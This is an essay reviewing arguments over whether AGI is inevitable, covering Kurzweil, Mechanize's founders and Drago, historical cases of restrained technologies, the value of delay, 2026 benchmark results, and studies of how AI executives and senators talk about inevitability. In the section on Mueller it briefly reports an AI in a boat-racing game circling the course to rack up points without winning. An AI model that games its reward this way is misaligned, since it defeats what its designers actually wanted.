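Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, has done the most to defend the idea of endless technological acceleration. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. Suppose a technology starts at 1, at first doubles every year, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years it has reached 31, almost the same as the 32 it would have reached with no ceiling. After ten years it has reached 506 rather than 1,024, and its growth soon levels off. Kurzweil argues that another technology with a higher ceiling then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and that enough successive S-curves keep total growth exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and expects human and machine intelligence to merge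 in the mid-2040s.

Exponential growth continues only if the next technology arrives before the current one levels off. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the whole series of technologies may form the lower half of one much larger S-curve. Kurzweil replied that they disagree only about when growth will level off. Past data can't settle this, because an exponential and an S-curve look alike early on. Modis has also underestimated growth before. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now about 92%. Economists have found that the productivity of research halves roughly every 13 years. At that rate, maintaining the same pace of discovery for 39 years would take eight times as much research, which might be possible if AI did most of it.

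Fisher and Severini distinguish people who call the transformation certain, as Vinge and Kurzweil do, from people who call it likely. Bostrom was in the second group in 2009, when he made the transformation conditional on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. Altman has taken both positions. He called the coming technological revolution "unstoppable" in 2021, but the plan for AGI he wrote two years later was much less certain.

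Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who thinks AGI is coming must defend three assumptions: that intelligence can exist outside biology and we could recognise it, that history works in much the same way over very long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Being certain of AGI requires being certain of all three. Someone who was 90% sure of each, and thought they were independent, should be only 73% sure that all three are true.

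I would be a mistake to treat all three as necessary, though.

Steady progress would also lead to AGI, only later, and after the results of 2026 a believer needs the trend to last for a few more years, not for decades. But the list omits an assumption that the claim of inevitability needs, which is that nobody will stop AGI from being built. Even if machine intelligence is feasible and the trend holds, governments could still forbid the next step.

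*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) handles this well. It breaks the forecast into separate conditions and makes one of them the chance that people don't deliberately slow AI down. The overall estimate looks far too low now, but the method is sound, because it treats restraint as a probability that people can change. (They can change it in the other direction too, since believing that AGI is inevitable is a reason to race for it.)

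### Inventors who never met

*The future of AI is already written* (2025) is the fullest recent defence of the stronger claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever it chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but can't stop it from reaching the valley floor. Luke Drago answered them section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual people, so both sides have a commercial interest in the debate.

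Mechanize's founders first cite simultaneous inventions. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Inventions also seem to appear soon after they become possible. The founders estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

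Drago agrees that many people will spot the same opportunity at once, but he denies that this fixes the order of inventions, since nothing forces engineers to develop tools for cyberattacks before tools for defence. Some inventions also came very late. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives the example of the flying shuttle in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). This simple device speeds up a loom, but nobody introduced it until 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years.

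Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor matters much. Suppose ten teams are working on something and each has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and if one team gives up it is still 96%. But if a law cut each team's chance to 3%, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall to 26%. Hall and Héroult were both free to smelt aluminium, so their case is evidence of what happens when one person drops out, but it shows very little about what happens when governments act together.

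### The wheel in Mexico

Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, monumental buildings, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations invented separately.

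The wheel is a poor example of an inevitable technology. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one over sixty miles long, but had no carts. A common explanation is that the region had no animals suitable for pulling them. Drago doesn't accept this, because people can push wheelbarrows themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

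There is no record of anyone in Mesoamerica deciding against wheels, so this is better evidence that a society can overlook a useful technology than that it can reject one. The Spanish conquest also supports Mechanize's argument. Two years after Cortés landed, the Spanish and their local allies had conquered the Aztec capital. A society can do without a powerful technology until a better-equipped society arrives, and no AI company or major government is as isolated as the Aztecs were.

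### A claim that gets narrower

Barnett and colleagues concede that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They think nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job for nearly the same price. For a technology with no substitute, they look to nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. Cloning, they argue, would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation without it is weak evidence that people can hold back a technology permanently. They conclude that people can delay a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" but can't give it up for good.

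Drago notes that the essay's claim is narrower by this point. The earlier claim was that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, and now it is that only the decisive ones are sure to appear. He also calls the thesis unfalsifiable. If people don't develop a technology, defenders of the thesis can say it was never decisive, and if it arrives late, they can say it was only delayed.

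He is half right. The claim about decisive advantages can be tested if somebody judges the advantage beforehand. A historian could collect what generals and investors said about technologies when they were first proposed, pick the ones they expected to be decisive, and count how many were built. The claim about delay can't be tested without a time limit, because a ban that had held for 500 years would still count as a delay. Barnett and colleagues give no date by which full automation must arrive.

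They also call economic incentives "unavoidable", though governments create many of them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that safety rules made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. An American utility that chose gas was therefore following incentives that regulators had changed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) similarly argues that AI forecasts in general tend to give too much weight to technical momentum and too little to institutions.

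### Whether full automation must win

The last step in Mechanize's argument is that AI which replaces workers will outcompete AI which helps them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. If a cleaner earns $150 a day and cleans ten rooms, each room costs $15. If a robot can clean a room for $5, a new tool would have to let her clean thirty rooms a day to match it, and sixty if the robot's price halved.

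Drago has two replies. First, only a few people can push AI forward, so they have power over its direction. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion, and then $500 million more when he said no. Second, automation creates its own opposition in the market, because people who fear losing their jobs will pay for tools that keep them competitive. With more customers, the makers of those tools could improve them faster, much as solar panels became cheaper as more people bought them.

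Drago's argument was more persuasive when he wrote it. It relied partly on the poor performance of AI agents in 2025, when critics called them "slop". By September 2026, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, was describing GPT-6 Astra as a fully capable engineer after trying it on practical work. Drago had also recognized a danger in his plan. Workers can buy tools that augment their work only while they have wages, so the market for those tools could collapse if automation comes first.

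Even so, a competitive advantage doesn't make automation inevitable. Firms compete under national laws, and a country could tax the robots or reserve some jobs for people. Mechanize answers that such a country would quickly fall far behind the others. That may well be true, but it is a claim about rivalry between states, which the comparison of cleaners and robots doesn't support.

Drago's weakest argument is about sincerity. Mechanize's essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job, and he thinks that people who really believed in inevitability wouldn't need to recruit. But someone can believe a technology is inevitable and still want it sooner. *Water Above the Ocean*, which accepts much of technological determinism, makes a better reply. Canada, India and the United States were all going to become independent of Britain, but how they did it mattered a great deal, since India's independence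 displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Going faster leaves less time to prepare, so anyone who speeds up AI still has to justify doing so.

### Seven cases

People who argue about whether we can control technology often mean different things by it. To delay a technology is to get it later. To steer it is to get a different version, or to get the safeguards first. To prevent it is never to get it at all. The two sides' main examples look like this:

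| Technology | What people held back | For how long | Was there a substitute? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | New plants, through bans or costly rules | Since about 1970 | Yes: coal, gas and hydroelectric power | Delay, and prevention in a few countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more countries | Since the 1940s | Partly: protection by an ally | Prevention in most countries, but not worldwide |
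| Human cloning | The birth of cloned babies | About one generation | Yes: ordinary reproduction and fertility treatment | Prevention so far |
| Encryption | Strong encryption, mainly its export from the US | About five years in the 1990s | Only weaker encryption | A short delay at most |
| Industrial machinery | Export of machines and skilled workers from Britain | 1780s to 1840s | Only slower methods | Some delay at most |
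| The wheel in Mesoamerica | Nothing by decision; wheels stayed on toys | Centuries, until the Spanish came | Yes: porters and canoes | Non-use, which ended with conquest |
| Renewable energy | Fossil fuels, by subsidising wind and solar power | Several decades | Subsidies helped to create one | Steering |

Restraint lasted longest where people had something else to use, as Mechanize's founders would expect. But encryption and industrial machinery, where restraint failed, were also easy to spread. Anyone could copy encryption software, and a skilled mechanic could carry a machine's design abroad in his head, whereas nobody could smuggle a nuclear power station. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous data centre, which is similarly hard to move, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. AI Impacts adds that inspectors may find it hard to tell a data centre that is training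 a new model from one that is updating a search engine.

Both sides of the debate over inevitability can cite the history of nuclear weapons. By Maas's count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have the weapons today. Some of the countries that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea, had an American promise of protection, though Sweden gave up its programme without belonging to any alliance. So governments can choose not to build a decisive weapon, even if others have it. But if a single AGI could kill everyone, as some people fear, restraint by most countries would not be enough, because one country could still build it.

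In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from this failure. One is that rivals won't think a plan is fair if it locks in one country's lead. Another is that a new technology can lead leaders to discuss radical proposals seriously for a short time, even if most of those proposals fail.

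Renewable energy is Drago's best case. Wind and solar power were once too expensive to compete, but governments and investors paid to develop them because coal was harming the climate, and now they compete on cost. Drago says renewables produce close to half of all electricity, but they supplied about a third in 2024, and his figure is nearer to their share of generating capacity. The shift didn't require a ban on coal, and the world still burns a great deal of it. The case is therefore good evidence that societies can steer the development of technology, but it is no evidence that they can prevent a technology altogether.

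### Who picked the examples

These cases are not a random sample. Barnett and colleagues picked bans that failed, and people who study restraint look for examples of it. AI Impacts reports that researchers on its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* brainstorm, ask other people, and search the literature, then choose a promising example. *Efficacy of AI Activism* covers six cases, with two to five hours of research on each.

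One clear case of the world giving up a decisive technology would refute the view that somebody always builds such technologies, but it wouldn't show how likely restraint is. If inventors had proposed 1,000 equally tempting technologies and people had given up 40, a researcher looking for restraint could fill a book with the 40 and never notice that they were 4% of the total.

Maas thinks there is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they cancelled. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union abandoned an early version of the internet. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when it was actually abandoned because of politics or a mistake. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills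 for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Some of Maas's explanations are too simple. He attributes the decline of the electric car in the early twentieth century to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring. But electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range, which would have put off touring drivers whatever they thought of petrol engines. Many of his examples are also expensive projects with doubtful benefits, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, and it is easier to give up something that probably won't work.

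AI Impacts chose cases where the benefits would be very large. One is geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even research on it. Another case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have saved more than a month in developing covid vaccines, but drug companies did not use them until after regulators had approved several.

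AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of this evidence. Nearly everyone would share the benefits of a cooler planet, so no company could profit from them, and a technology is easier to forgo when nobody can profit from it. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make. Maas also thinks AI is a hard case for restraint, because the technologies people have abandoned tended to be far from completion, with nothing to sell in the meantime. One of his examples is an American military programme to build "machines that think", which the Pentagon's research agency cancelled in the early 1990s. Others continued working on AI and eventually found customers.

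There is no close precedent for a technology as valuable as AGI might be. Besiroglu and Erdil recognised this in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), two years before the Mechanize essay. They called the record of regulating technologies that could raise output tenfold "sparse", and suggested the inventions of early farming and the Industrial Revolution as the nearest comparisons. They concluded only that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, and that there was no strong reason to expect a delay of several decades. *Efficacy of AI Activism* rejects such comparisons, treating technologies with very broad uses as a poor guide to restraining AI. The historical argument depends heavily on which comparison is used, and there is no way to determine from the history alone which is right.

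### What a delay is worth

Delay can be useful, though Mechanize's founders treat it as a kind of defeat. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits, but because development is irreversible, holding back now preserves the option of stopping later.

A simple example shows why the option to wait is valuable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI would bring benefits worth 100 and a 20% chance that it would do harm worth 400. Building it now has an expected value of zero (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400). Now suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether AGI would be beneficial or harmful, but would reduce the benefits from 100 to 95. Society could then build AGI only if it would be beneficial, and the expected value would be 76 (0.8 × 95).

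Waiting is useful only if people learn from it and can still stop if the news is bad. *Technology Speed Limits* concludes that the 2023 letter asking for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and have taught people a great deal. But *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agree that they should. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Companies are also trying to automate AI research, and once they have made a dangerous model, nobody could verify that they had deleted every copy. The paper acknowledges that no one knows how many chips in how many places would be too many.

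If that is right, governments could keep the option of preventing AGI by delaying it. If they wait for certainty before acting, they could be able only to steer its development. Calls for a slowdown in 2026 were mostly calls for delay.

### Is AGI too vague to be inevitable?

Some critics think there is nothing to debate, because "AGI" doesn't name a real thing. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues this in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). The Internet Governance Project, which he directs, had already announced that he had found three fallacies behind fears of AGI (IGP 2024). These are the idea that a machine can have general intelligence at all, anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it had human motives), and the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would gain power over the physical world.

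Only the fallacy about general intelligence bears on whether AGI is inevitable, since the others concern how dangerous it would be. Mueller's example of anthropomorphism, reported by Georgia Tech, is a boat-racing game in which an AI scored more points by circling the course than by winning the race. He says this was a fault in the scoring, not a sign of independence. He is right about the fault, but the example also shows that an AI can do something its designers didn't want without having motives. Mueller also argues that society decides how far AI can go, through means such as copyright law and drug regulators. This objection to inevitability would apply even if "AGI" were perfectly defined.

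AGI could be inevitable even if the term is vague. Middle age has no exact starting day, but anyone who lives to sixty reaches it. The bigger problem is that people measure AGI in different ways. Hanna and Bender note that Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition of AGI, even though Meta is trying to build it. They also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words from other words.

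The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that description. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, for a model that had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Anthropic's latest model had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. If a system can do this by predicting words, predicting words doesn't limit it much. Astra also scored nearly perfectly on one version of ARC-AGI-3, but according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, the team behind the benchmark warned that this would not prove general intelligence.

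AI does less well on work that is harder to grade. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its own staff's jobs by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

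Epoch tried again in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the marking was the same, that is a big improvement on the 65% from less than a month earlier. But a worker who gets 82% of the way through every task may still finish none of them to the required standard, leaving a colleague to find and fix the rest.

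AI's abilities are uneven even among the things it does well. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in programming. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do on a computer. He called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, by that standard. He noted that his definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most actual jobs.

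So the critics were wrong to suggest that there was nothing to build, but they are still right that "AGI is inevitable" is a different claim depending on what AGI means. Developers have almost built AGI in Mollick's sense, and it is too late to prevent. Nobody has yet built what Mechanize's founders want, which is machines that can do every job, and governments still have time to affect whether anyone does.

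## Studies of what AI companies and lawmakers say

Critics of AGI-ism say that the heads of AI companies talk as if there is nothing to decide about AGI, and that lawmakers have adopted the same language. This matters because governments will use the time they have only if the people running them think they have a choice. Since 2025, several researchers have studied this language by closely reading essays, manifestos and testimony. Most of them use the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring.

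### Two essays by chief executives

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about 1,000 words long, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times longer. Both men published their essays on their personal websites in the autumn of 2024. Barkett studied how each essay's wording presents choices and found four rhetorical moves that the two share.

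Barkett uses the term "self-exemption" for when someone disowns the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei, for example, explained that he had avoided writing about AI's benefits partly because he disliked leaders who talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he then forecast the end of most disease.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting something people chose to do as the next stage of history. Altman moved from the Stone Age to the Industrial Age in one sentence and then wrote of a "path to the Intelligence Age". Barkett argues that the word "path" implies a destination that exists whether or not anyone chooses to go there. Altman also summed up decades of rival research programmes and investment decisions as "deep learning worked".

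In "qualified acknowledgment", an author admits a problem but continues as if it made no difference. For example, Altman acknowledged that jobs would change, but said he had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and added that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

"Implicit indispensability" means making a company seem necessary without advertising it. Neither man mentioned investors or market share, and by Barkett's count, Amodei named Anthropic only twice. Both wrote about what "we" can do, which could mean humanity or the company, and both described benefits for the world's poor that depend on somebody building the AI.

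Some of these moves are less well supported than others. As an example of self-exemption in Altman's essay, Barkett cites the remark that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". Altman is admitting a risk there, not disowning prophecy, so the remark belongs under qualified acknowledgment. The essays therefore clearly share three moves at most.

Barkett's main evidence that Amodei treats AGI as inevitable is a passage saying that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". That passage describes a trend towards democracy and the rule of law, not AGI, and Amodei doesn't call even that trend inevitable. Altman wrote that his path was paved with "compute, energy, and human will", and if the path requires human will, people could decide not to follow it.

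Implicit indispensability has a different problem because almost anything an executive wrote could count as an example. Barkett treats leaving Anthropic out as a subtle kind of promotion, but praising the company would have been promotion too. A charity's appeal for a new hospital would probably contain the same move, along with an admission that money can't solve everything. Barkett didn't compare the essays with texts from outside AI, so the study can't show whether the moves are specific to AI companies or common among people seeking support for any big project.

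Barkett thinks the likeness matters because rivals have good reasons to sound different. If they sound the same anyway, something about their shared position is probably responsible. But former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic, and the two essays came out within weeks of each other, so a common background or imitation could explain much of the likeness, and Barkett accepts that they may explain some of it. The claim is hard to test because it covers only companies in the same position as these two, and Barkett says there are no others, though Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next.

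### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote memos on what the speakers took for granted. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that AI is inevitable, and that American companies that build AI are promoting American values.

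In his testimony to senators, Altman assumed that AGI was inevitable without saying so. He told them that OpenAI could release its systems gradually, so that people had time to get used to them, or build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice, because OpenAI could also choose not to build it.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, is Leach's best example of a lawmaker using inevitability to rule something out. At the second hearing, he mentioned the experts who wanted to pause AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He said companies were in a gold rush, with no rules and hardly anyone to enforce them. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal set the idea aside by predicting that it wouldn't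 happen, without saying that it would be harmful, although as a senator he was one of the few people who could have changed the outcome.

But Leach goes too far in concluding that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider limiting the companies' power. Blumenthal had ruled out a pause, but his complaint that the gold rush had no rules suggests he wanted some. That September, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would require developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to get a licence.

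Leach also argues that senators adopted these beliefs from the industry, and some of the evidence fits. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that OpenAI's systems "aren't yet capable" of such things. At the second, Blumenthal mentioned curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Other evidence doesn't fit. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia, and then Senator Cory Booker, saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got the metaphor from him.

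The industry's presence is also harder to measure than Leach suggests. The abstract describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and the findings put the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But Leach's own list has 21 names:

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and something else | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
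| No link to the technology industry | 8 |

Industry witnesses are a majority only if they include people such as Gary Marcus, a professor who told the senators that AGI was not close "despite all of the media hype".

Leach notices a contradiction in the industry's testimony, in which witnesses called AI unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation could stall it. The belief about American values helps explain how they could hold both views. Someone can consistently believe that AI will arrive anyway, but that it will come from China if America regulates too much. That argument may be wrong, but it gives senators a reason to avoid strict rules even if they could pass them.

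The passage in Leach's paper most useful to Morozov is a remark by Michael Rothschild, who thought capitalism was inevitable. Rothschild said that being for or against a natural phenomenon is a waste of energy. Blumenthal's comment about the pause has a similar form. Leach drew this parallel, and no senator did, so it shows only that the arguments are similar, not that one came from the other.

The "(Mis)" in Leach's title is a judgement about truth, and parts of it have not held up. Leach writes that AI models only copy and predict, however large they get, and treats talk of future discoveries as hype. Altman's claim that OpenAI's tools might one day help people make new discoveries was speculative in 2023, but it has since come true in mathematics.

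### Promises without a deadline

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to explain why excitement about AGI has lasted so long. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some vague later date, so nobody can show that the promise has failed. Ordinary hype is about a product that should arrive soon, and it collapses when the product disappoints.

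Belsunces Gonçalves collected statements by AGI's promoters and sorted them by nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The vagueness helps the promoters, because an investor who wants cheap labour and one who wants new medicines can both put money into AGI. In one of the statements, from 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI could cure terrible diseases and find new sources of energy, and that people would then "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy".

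Several of the statements in the paper have dates, and though the forecasts are imprecise, people alive today can find out whether they were right. The claim about the galaxy can't be checked for a very long time. Hassabis said AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032.

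Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, and discloses using ChatGPT to help find some of the material. The paper dates the Future of Life Institute's pause letter to six days after Altman's first Senate appearance, but the letter came eight weeks before it. The mistake matters a little because the paper presents the hearing and the letter as a sequence of events that set off worldwide media coverage.

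A bigger difficulty is that the paper groups together people with opposing views on regulation. Belsunces Gonçalves says that AGI serves a "cyberlibertarian" programme, meaning one that combines faith in free markets with hostility to democratic regulation. The paper includes Eliezer Yudkowsky among the cyberlibertarians, although he wrote an article for Time in 2023 asking for AI development to be shut down entirely, which only governments could do, through very heavy regulation.

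### Inevitability among the critics

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) covers critics of the industry as well as its supporters. It examines one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) statement on the danger of extinction, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of each text, including whether its writers thought people could change AI's course.

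Researchers found determinism, the belief that AI is on a fixed course, in the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments build a global "off switch". Andreessen expects abundance if governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless communities take control of it. So the belief isn't limited to people who profit from it.

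However, each of these forecasts is conditional. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. DAIR even defends the right to refuse to build a technology, which is far from treating technology as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev stretch the word again when they find a "subtle determinism" in the EU's AI Act because it sorts systems into categories of risk in advance. By that standard, it is hard to think of a safety law that wouldn't be determinist.

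They also summarise two larger studies of how governments and lobbyists talk. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they wanted different things from it. This supports the critics and extends the finding well beyond Silicon Valley. Bakiner (2023), however, read 302 responses to the draft of the AI Act and found wide disagreement about what AI is and how far the law can steer it.

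### When the same people say the opposite

Amodei is a good test of these findings because he has written so much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, which implies that he does not think the outcome of AI is already settled. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he also saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, although Barkett presents the essay as a prophecy of democracy's permanent victory.

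But AGI could be inevitable even if doom is not, and Amodei dismisses the idea of stopping the technology in the same essay. He seems to think people can choose how AGI turns out but have very little choice about whether it comes, a narrower view than the one Barkett describes.

His reasoning about doom also applies to his own position. If people stop trying to prevent a catastrophe, or AGI, because they think it is certain, they make it more likely.

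Altman is less consistent. His texts from 2021 and 2024 are determinist, but those from 2023 and 2025 are much more cautious, so a study's conclusion about him would depend on which texts it used.

For that reason, the choice of texts matters more than the skill of the reader. In a stronger study, researchers would collect everything each leader published over a fixed period and decide beforehand what counts as a claim of inevitability. Two people would then sort the passages separately, without knowing who wrote them, and do the same with similar texts from another industry. None of the four papers did this. Barkett and Leach each worked alone, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have found the same themes.

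The papers also don't provide evidence about effects on readers. Barkett says that the method can't show whether anyone was persuaded. Oldenburg and Papyshev don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

### Which ideology is it?

Some of the industry's critics agree with Morozov that belief in AGI is ideological but disagree about which ideology it is. One way to compare their answers is to imagine that a government nationalised OpenAI and did not need it to make a profit. This would remove the commercial pressure that much of Morozov's argument depends on.

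Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded DAIR after Google forced her out, and the philosopher Émile Torres would expect it to change very little. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Their acronym covers seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
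- Extropianism, an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a technological singularity
- cosmism, which looks forward to minds spreading through the universe
- Rationalism, an internet community that tries to reason better and worries a great deal about AI
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with the money and time available
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future

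Gebru and Torres argue that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenicists survive in the movement to build AGI, and that its leaders use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. If they are right, profit is a secondary motive, and OpenAI would still pursue the same utopia if it were nationalised and kept the same staff.

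The historical link is real in at least one case, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins are weak evidence about the people who hold it now. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, and calculating a correlation today isn't practising eugenics. Gebru and Torres need evidence about present motives, and the seven movements don't share a single motive.

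In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything and complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting all of them. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh wrote a reply called *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. As its title suggests, they object on behalf of a left-wing tradition of hope about technology that the acronym groups with the rest. They were still making this argument in November 2025, on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?*

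Gebru and Torres can explain some things that Morozov can't. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and Amodei wants the government to have a veto over dangerous models. Both positions fit effective altruism, and neither sounds much like neoliberalism. Morozov's account better fits Andreessen, who wrote that markets are how we take care of strangers. The industry's leaders may not share an ideology.

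The AI Now Institute focuses more on who gains from the belief than on where it came from. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything takes priority over any particular solution. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway, so AGI is a better bet. The institute's argument is close to Morozov's complaint about adaptation, and it cites his book on solutionism.

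It differs from him over the state, which it sees as the companies' main backer. It finds a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly for fear of Japan. Reagan was as close to a neoliberal president as the United States has had, and he still paid for an ambitious military plan to advance AI. If rivalry between states drives the quest for AGI, a nationalised OpenAI might race even harder. (The institute adds that the programme failed because it relied on more computing power and data instead of new science. After the results of 2026, that is no longer much of a warning.)

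Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, contradicts Morozov more directly. He links the dream of overcoming every natural limit to ideologies he calls authoritarian and "post-neoliberal", so in his view the politics of technology has moved beyond the doctrine Morozov blames. Burrows (2026) argues that *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book popular with libertarians in the technology industry, anticipated and advocated today's concentrated private ownership of AI. Burrows is closer to Morozov, but also gives state contracts a large part in the present arrangement.

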